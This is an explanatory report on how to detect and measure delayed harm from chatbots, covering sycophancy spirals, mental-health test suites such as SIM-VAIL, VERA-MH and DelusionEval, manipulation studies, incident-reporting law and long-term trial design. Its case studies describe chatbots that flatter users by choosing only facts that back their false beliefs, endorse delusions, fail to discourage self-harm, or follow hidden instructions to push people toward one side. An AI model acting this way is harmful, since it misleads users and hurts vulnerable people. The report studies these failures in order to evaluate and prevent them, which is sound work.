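For an undecided user this is 0.40, the same as with an impartial chatbot, but it rises as the user becomes more convinced of the falsehood and passes 0.5 when *q* is about 0.71. A user who has heard three more misleading facts than accurate ones is past that point, and from then on the conversation tends to strengthen their false belief. If the conversation went on indefinitely, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 0.8% of those talking to an impartial chatbot.

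A fact-checker who read the transcript would pass every message. They would find the fault only if they saw the facts the chatbot left out, or noticed over many rounds that the facts it chose matched the user's opinion.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often it is. Spirals were much rarer for this user. But even a chatbot that stated only true facts caused spirals more often than an impartial one when at least 20% of its responses were sycophantic. The researchers suspect that users find selective truths harder to detect than inventions.

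The researchers describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a spiral. That is true only if people have no other source of information, as in the simulation. Someone worried about a vaccine can also ask a doctor, and many people start with a firm opinion that a few odd facts won't shift. The researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily, but they report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on these values. The simulation is good evidence that a spiral can happen without a false statement or a careless user, but it can't show how often spirals happen in real conversations.

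### How tests of long conversations work

The simplest long test follows a script. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes one with 16 cases, each made up of 12 messages from a user whose delusion grows. Graders score whether the AI model confirms the delusion, helps with harmful plans or suggests getting help. The weakness of a script is that the user's messages stay the same however well the model responds.

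Many newer tests solve this by having a second language model play the user. The researchers give it a profile that the tested model can't see, which might include a mental health condition and a goal. The two models then talk for many turns, and a third grades the conversation.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, called SIM-VAIL. The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five conditions, including depression, psychosis and OCD, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance, permission for something risky or an exclusive bond with the chatbot. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The grader scored each response and each whole conversation for 13 kinds of mental health risk.

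Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Often the chatbot did something that would be kind in another setting, such as validating a feeling, but in a way that reinforced the user's condition. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

Part of that increase may come from the simulated users, because the researchers had instructed them to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. But there is also direct evidence that one bad response makes later ones worse. The researchers took 482 conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning response with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's responses scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale than without the change, which is a small effect.

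Scores for concerning behaviour were lowest for users with OCD and for users who wanted reassurance. Chatbots may handle these users well, but if the harm from reassurance builds up over, say, forty answers in a week, a test that stops after ten turns would miss it.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) designed *VERA-MH* to test how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. It uses 100 simulated users at different levels of risk, including 10 with none, and the recommended setup is two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user. The grader follows a flow chart of up to 35 questions, starting with the most serious failures. It rates whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the person towards human help, was supportive, and was clear about the limits of AI.

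In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared an earlier version of the grader with clinicians. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the grader agreed with their majority view at 0.81. In half of the conversations, the grader marked the chatbot as having seriously failed to check whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

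That is strong agreement, but two weaknesses matter for safety. The AI grader missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that clinicians placed in the most harmful category, depending on which model was used. The simulated users were also poor at hiding things when told to. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user talked about suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. People who barely hint at such thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so a test needs to portray them accurately.

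*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of simulated users. The transcripts come from 18 people who said that conversations with chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for instance through delusions. The model being tested receives part of a transcript, usually up to 20 messages, and writes the next response. A grader then checks the response for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user.

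Longer histories made some behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, responses failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual history and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added the 350 messages before it. A developer who tested only short conversations would have underestimated the problem.

The test also shows how hard it is to reproduce a harmful conversation. In the original transcripts, which came mostly from GPT-4o, the rate of delusional behaviour was 86.2%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same histories and had it respond again, the rate fell to 50.3%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the original product may have had features their test lacked, such as memory of earlier conversations. They also expected a fall from regression to the mean, because they had picked these passages for their harmful responses. The 50.3% is therefore the right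 baseline for judging whether newer models have improved. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, still a large improvement.

| Test | User | Length | What the grader scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | Simulated, 30 profiles | Up to 10 turns | Each response and the whole conversation, for 13 kinds of risk |
| VERA-MH (Belli and colleagues) | Simulated, 100 profiles | Up to 30 turns | The whole conversation, on five aspects of handling suicide risk |
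| DelusionEval (Moore and colleagues) | Messages from 18 real people | Usually up to 20 messages, with hundreds more in some runs | One new response at a time, for 16 behaviours |

All three tests treat each conversation as separate and give the chatbot no memory of previous ones. They can detect harm that builds up during one long conversation, but not a habit that forms over months of short chats.

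### What the grader knows about the user

A grader can also miss harm because it has no information about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Safe for Whom?* They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have large debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. An AI grader then scored each response twice on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of these profiles.

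When scored without a user profile, the responses got about 5 (safe). When scored with the profile, they stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for users with low vulnerability, but fell to 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users. This happened with all three models and in both subjects.

The researchers added up to five details from the profile to each question to test whether real users would get safer advice by mentioning the important facts themselves. This did not close the gap, whether the researchers chose the details that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention.

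Kempermann and colleagues did not check their grader against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A grader that has read about someone's debts and illness may also mark down any advice, however good. Researchers could test this by having the grader score responses that a professional wrote for that particular person. If those also scored 3, the grader would be reacting to the profile rather than the advice.

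Still, the direction of the result is plausible. An average can hide harm to a vulnerable minority, so developers could report separate scores for each group, as Kempermann and colleagues do.

### Do better scores mean better outcomes?

A test score is a surrogate, so agreement between the grader and clinicians doesn't show that the score predicts what happens to users.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home,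 such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the AI models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

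In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion, since only about a third of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

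Standard tests did not predict these failures. The researchers selected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found that a model's score on them had little relation to how well people did with its help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

Simulated patients did not predict them either. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A simulation that is uniformly too optimistic could still help identify which medical problems people would struggle with, so the researchers estimated how much real users' scores rose for each one-point rise in the simulated score. A value of 1 would mean that the two rose equally. For naming conditions, the values were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three chatbots, so real scores did not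 rise with simulated ones. For choosing what to do, the values were between 0.20 and 0.33.

These estimates are imprecise because the trial used only ten medical problems. Participants also imagined their symptoms, and someone who is really in pain might describe it more fully. The chatbots are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. But a lack of medical knowledge did not hold these models back, so higher exam scores alone would not fix the problem. The trial measured decisions that people made within minutes. If test scores can't predict those, developers have little reason to expect them to predict outcomes months later.

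Bean's team used a fairly basic simulated patient, and more sophisticated ones may do better. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that simulators based on detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for human evaluators. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users and found that the simulators made tasks easier for the AI and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction. In a test like SIM-VAIL, where the simulated user tries to provoke a failure, simulators could instead make the task harder for the AI than real users would.

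*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested more directly whether an AI model's behaviour predicts its effect on people. In the study, 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India made decisions about public policy, money or health. Some discussed the decision with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one side, and others read information cards. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative tactics and measured how much people changed their beliefs and actions. How often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. The researchers say that if the link had been strong, developers could have used the count before release to estimate a model's effect on people.

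A poor score can still justify delaying a release. A company doesn't need a trial to know that it should fix a chatbot that encourages suicide. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that manipulation is wrong even when it fails. A good score is harder to interpret, and Moore and colleagues warn against treating one on their test as evidence that a model is clinically safe. Everyone in their study had reported harm, so the transcripts can't show which of the 16 behaviours separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Comparing the transcripts with long conversations from people who weren't harmed would help.

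Trial-level validation would need results from many models. SIM-VAIL has scores for nine chatbots, which is more than most tests have, but that would not be enough. With only nine, even a correlation of 0.6 between scores and how users fared could easily be due to chance.

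## How can delayed harm be measured once an AI system is in use?

To check whether an AI system's pre-release score predicts harm, researchers need to know what happened to people who used the system after its release. Companies and governments already collect some of this information, and new laws will require more. Most of it describes individual cases where something went badly wrong. To learn whether the system makes bad outcomes more common, researchers also need the total number of users and a control group.

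### Incident databases and company scans

An incident database is a collection of cases in which an AI system may have caused harm. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) singles out the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers its cases from news reports. The monitor can draw attention to unexpected kinds of harm, but the number of cases depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover. For example, it will probably include a death that leads to a lawsuit, but it won't include someone who gradually stops calling friends.

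AI companies can see far more because they have access to the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, for instance at the expense of their relationships. These groups overlap. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people.

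The estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. They also describe a single week. If the same people showed signs of attachment every week, they would make up 0.15% of users over a year. If the group were completely different each week, it would add up to

52 × 0.15% = 7.8%

of a stable population of users. The first case would be a small group with a lasting problem, and the second a much larger group with a brief one. OpenAI would have to follow the same accounts over time to tell them apart.

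Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress or eased it. Some of these people would have been suicidal that week anyway, and some may have opened ChatGPT because they were. If a new version made suicidal planning 10% more common among users, the weekly figure would rise from 0.15% to 0.165%. An influx of new users could easily cause or hide a change of that size.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%. The estimate is based on judgments of individual responses, and the clinicians who helped score responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The company did not report whether the people in those conversations did better afterwards.

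In another post, OpenAI says that recognising risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. It tested safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise such risk, and found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. So the feature didn't annoy people, but approval ratings would not have given OpenAI a reason to add it.

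### What the law requires companies to report

Since August 2025, EU law has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, began only in August 2026.

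Companies can meet the requirement by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under the code, a company must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The report must describe the harm, the events that led to it, the model's part in them, and any related patterns in the company's monitoring data, such as near misses, but it does not have to include how many people used the model.

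These rules suit sudden disasters better than slow harms. The company has to give at least approximate start and end dates for the incident, but a gradual loss of skill or friends has no obvious dates. Someone also has to suspect that the model caused the harm, so a rise in something common, such as depression, tends to go unreported.

A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, including some that employers and schools use to make decisions about people. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. By late July 2026, the Commission had still not published its final guidance on reporting incidents involving high-risk systems. A chatbot that gives personal advice will usually fall outside this category.

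OpenAI has further duties because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. The law firm Burges Salmon says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI will have to assess risks to users' physical and mental well-being, pay for independent audits and give approved outside researchers access to data. But the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU by OpenAI's count. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many questions will be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. One is how much researchers will learn about conversations that involve no search.

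California's *SB 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell the state each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The law limits the report to these items, so it will not include the number of users. If a company's referrals double, the public won't know whether more users were in crisis, the company had twice as many users, or its software had become better at detecting distress.

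A second law, Adam's Law, bears the name of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these dates:

- From 1 July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Those that admit children must also give the public a way to report incidents to them.
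- By 1 January 2028, the state's Attorney General must set up a channel for complaints about companion chatbots.
- By 1 January 2029, companies must have their first independent child safety audit, though those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Investigators will be able to study these cases in detail. As with the DelusionEval transcripts, they will also need to compare these cases with conversations from similar people who were not harmed.

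| Source of information | What it counts | Denominator | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Cases that reach the news | No | No |
| OpenAI's estimates | Users who show signs of crisis or attachment | Yes, weekly users | No |
| EU serious incident reports | Serious harms that a company links to its model | No | No |
| California's annual reports | Referrals to crisis services | No | No |
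| California's complaint channels | Complaints and reported incidents | No | No |

Companies could add a control group themselves. Adam's Law requires audit reports to describe how a company tested whether its safety measures work. A randomised comparison would be a good test, but the law doesn't require one.

### Comparing users within a product

A company decides who gets which version of its product, so it can easily create a control group. Most A/B tests last only days or weeks, but some companies also keep a small random group of users out of all their experiments for much longer. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a holdout group at Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests every day. Comparing the holdout group with other users shows the combined effect of many changes, including effects that develop slowly. Collis's team realised that the group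 could also serve as a nine-year experiment on the effects of advertising.

An AI company could similarly keep 1% of its users on an older version for six months, then survey both groups about loneliness or test how well they perform a skill without AI. This would show whether the new version was worse than the old one. Detecting a harm that both versions cause would require some people to go without the AI, as in the trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop using it.

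A long experiment raises another question, which is whether the product has changed its users or they are only reacting to what is in front of them. Google's search advertising team needed to know this because people who see too many bad ads may learn to ignore all ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they separated the two effects. They gave two random groups different versions of the search page, usually for about three months, and then gave both groups the same version. If *E* is the immediate effect of the version and *L* is the lasting change in the users, then

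difference during the experiment = *E* + *L*

difference afterwards = *L*.

Suppose that a company gives one group a more flattering chatbot for three months. By the end, people in this group ask it about personal decisions six times a month, compared with four times in the control group. Both groups then get the ordinary chatbot, and the figures become 4.5 and 4. Of the original difference of two questions a month, 0.5 was a habit that people had acquired and kept, and 1.5 depended on having the flattering version. (These figures are invented.)

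Researchers using this design learn nothing about *L* until the experiment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues solved this by picking a fresh random sample each day from people who nearly always saw the old version, and showing them the new one for that day. Both this sample and the long-term group saw the new version, so any difference between them came from the long-term group's months of experience with it. This let the researchers track how users changed while the experiment was still running. It would be harder to do with a chatbot, because people would probably notice if their assistant had a different personality for a day.

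Short tests could suggest that more ads would bring in more revenue, but the longer experiments showed that people learned to click less. Because of these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers tracked people through cookies, small files that many users delete, so they also checked that the effect was not limited to the people they could follow. The quality of the ads predicted how users' behavior changed, which would be unlikely if the cookies were responsible.

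*Focus on the Long-Term* describes a model that Google's team later built to predict lasting changes from quick measurements. AI companies would like to have this kind of surrogate, but Google's relied on years of long experiments. The effects of changing the look of the page were also much harder to predict than the effects of changing the choice of ads.

Google can easily count clicks, but most of the harms that matter here happen outside the chat, where they are harder to count. The method is also poor at detecting harm that lasts only as long as someone uses the product. If a chatbot takes up the evenings a person used to spend with friends, and the person starts seeing them again once the chatbot changes, *L* will be zero even though the person lost three months of company. Researchers should therefore report both differences.

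### How many people would it take?

Rare harms need very large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 at the usual 5% threshold, the sample-size formula for trials gives about 23,500 people per group. With that many people, researchers would expect 23.5 cases in the control group and 47 in the other. The difference between the two counts would vary by chance with a standard error of about

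√(23.5 + 47) ≈ 8.4,

so the expected difference is 23.5/8.4 = 2.8 standard errors. The threshold for significance is 1.96, and the remaining 0.84 is what gives the experiment its 80% chance of crossing it.

For a product with 100 million users, the total of 47,000 people is about one user in 2,100. A university study of that size would need about 75 times as many people as researchers recruited for the trial of giving up ChatGPT. Paying each person $40 would cost almost $1.9 million before any data analysis. Many late-stage drug trials cost far more, so a large public funder could afford it, but few university researchers could.

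In practice both would need more people. If only 40% of users answer the final survey, the company has to enrol about 59,000 per group to get 23,500 answers, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. If half the people assigned to the new version never use it, the group's risk rises only to 1.5 in 1,000, and the number needed increases to about 78,000 per group.

Instead of surveying people, a company could scan the conversations in both groups for signs of crisis. Detecting a 10% increase from OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania would take about 2.35 million people per group, which only a company could manage. But the version of the chatbot can affect what people tell it. A model that gently asks whether someone is thinking about suicide will get more "yes" answers than one that changes the subject, so the safer model could look more dangerous. The most serious outcomes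 should therefore be measured using another source, such as hospital records. A health service has those records but can't assign people to chatbot versions, so a good study would probably need the company and the health service to work together.

### Who sees the results and who can stop the experiment?

At present the company would see the data, interpret them and decide what to do. The laws above give outsiders only limited access. California's Attorney General can obtain a full audit report if there is cause, but must keep it confidential, and the public gets a summary. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The office could ask such a company for the results of an experiment, but it would first have to know that the experiment existed.

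Medical trials use independent monitoring boards for this problem, and an AI company could set one up too. Before the experiment, the company would publish the outcomes it planned to measure and the rules for stopping the experiment, and promise to publish the results whatever they were. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite some of its own testers' doubts, so a board that can only give advice may not be enough. The arrangement would be stronger if the company committed in advance to withdrawing a version when the board asked.

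Stopping a trial of an AI system would be easier than stopping a drug trial. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while clinics have to contact every patient who takes a trial drug. But switching versions would not undo a lasting change in the users.

Companies also have a reason not to measure delayed harm, because a careful experiment that finds it could become evidence in court. Adam's Law allows penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and a company that never measured the harm might find it easier to say that it didn't know. The EU has tried to reduce this worry for incident reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Lawmakers could offer similar protection for experiments, but too much protection would deprive injured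 people of evidence they need.

### Does the comparison with medicine hold up?

An AI company may replace its model several times during a one-year trial, whereas a drug such as flecainide stays the same. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* points out that rapid updates will also complicate the EU's risk assessments. Updates are a serious problem for testing one version for years, but less of a problem for testing a design choice that lasts from one version to the next, such as whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations or whether the company trains it on users' thumbs-up ratings. Researchers can keep that choice different between two groups while both receive every other update, including urgent safety fixes that a group on an old version might miss. The result would still be an average over several models, and the next one might behave differently.

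People also take a drug for a particular illness and at a known dose, whereas they use the same chatbot for recipes, code and marriage problems. An average over all users could hide harm to a few. For example, suppose a change to the chatbot makes the 5% of users who talk to it for company lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else. A trial of only those users would need 392 people per group to detect the effect. In a random sample of all users, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 157,000 people per group. Researchers should therefore look at people's earlier use or survey them to identify those most likely to be affected before assigning anyone to a group. They can't select people by how they use the new version, because the new version may have changed how they use the chatbot.

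Blinding is difficult too, because people can tell whether they have a chatbot. Talking therapies pose the same difficulty, but researchers still test them. Researchers can hide which of two versions of a chatbot a person has, as they did in the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, though users of a real product may compare their experiences online. A trial should also include some outcomes that people's beliefs about the chatbot hardly affect, such as exam results or hospital admissions.

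The objection about consent and privacy is harder to answer. Companies routinely run A/B tests without asking each user, but following someone's friendships, skills or health for a year requires permission, and the people most attached to a chatbot may refuse. One solution is for the company to compare all users on the few things it can already measure, while a smaller group of volunteers also agrees to surveys or to the use of their medical records. An independent organisation could link the records and give the company only group totals. Researchers could check whether the volunteers resemble other users at the start, but not whether the two groups would have reacted similarly. Children are the hardest case. Adam's Law restricts what companies may do with children's data, with an exception for protecting users' safety, but it isn't clear how much research that exception would cover.

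Finally, a trial delays benefits for the people who have to wait. Therapy chatbots have relieved depression in trials, so withholding a good one can hurt people who need it. But the control group can be small. If a company with 100 million users holds back 1% for three months, the other 99 million get the new version immediately, and the rest get it once the comparison ends. It's also uncertain in advance whether those who wait are missing out. In CAST, the patients on placebo did better. The argument for waiting is weakest when a company already knows that the old version is dangerous. If it has stopped its chatbot from encouraging suicide, it should give everyone the new version at once.
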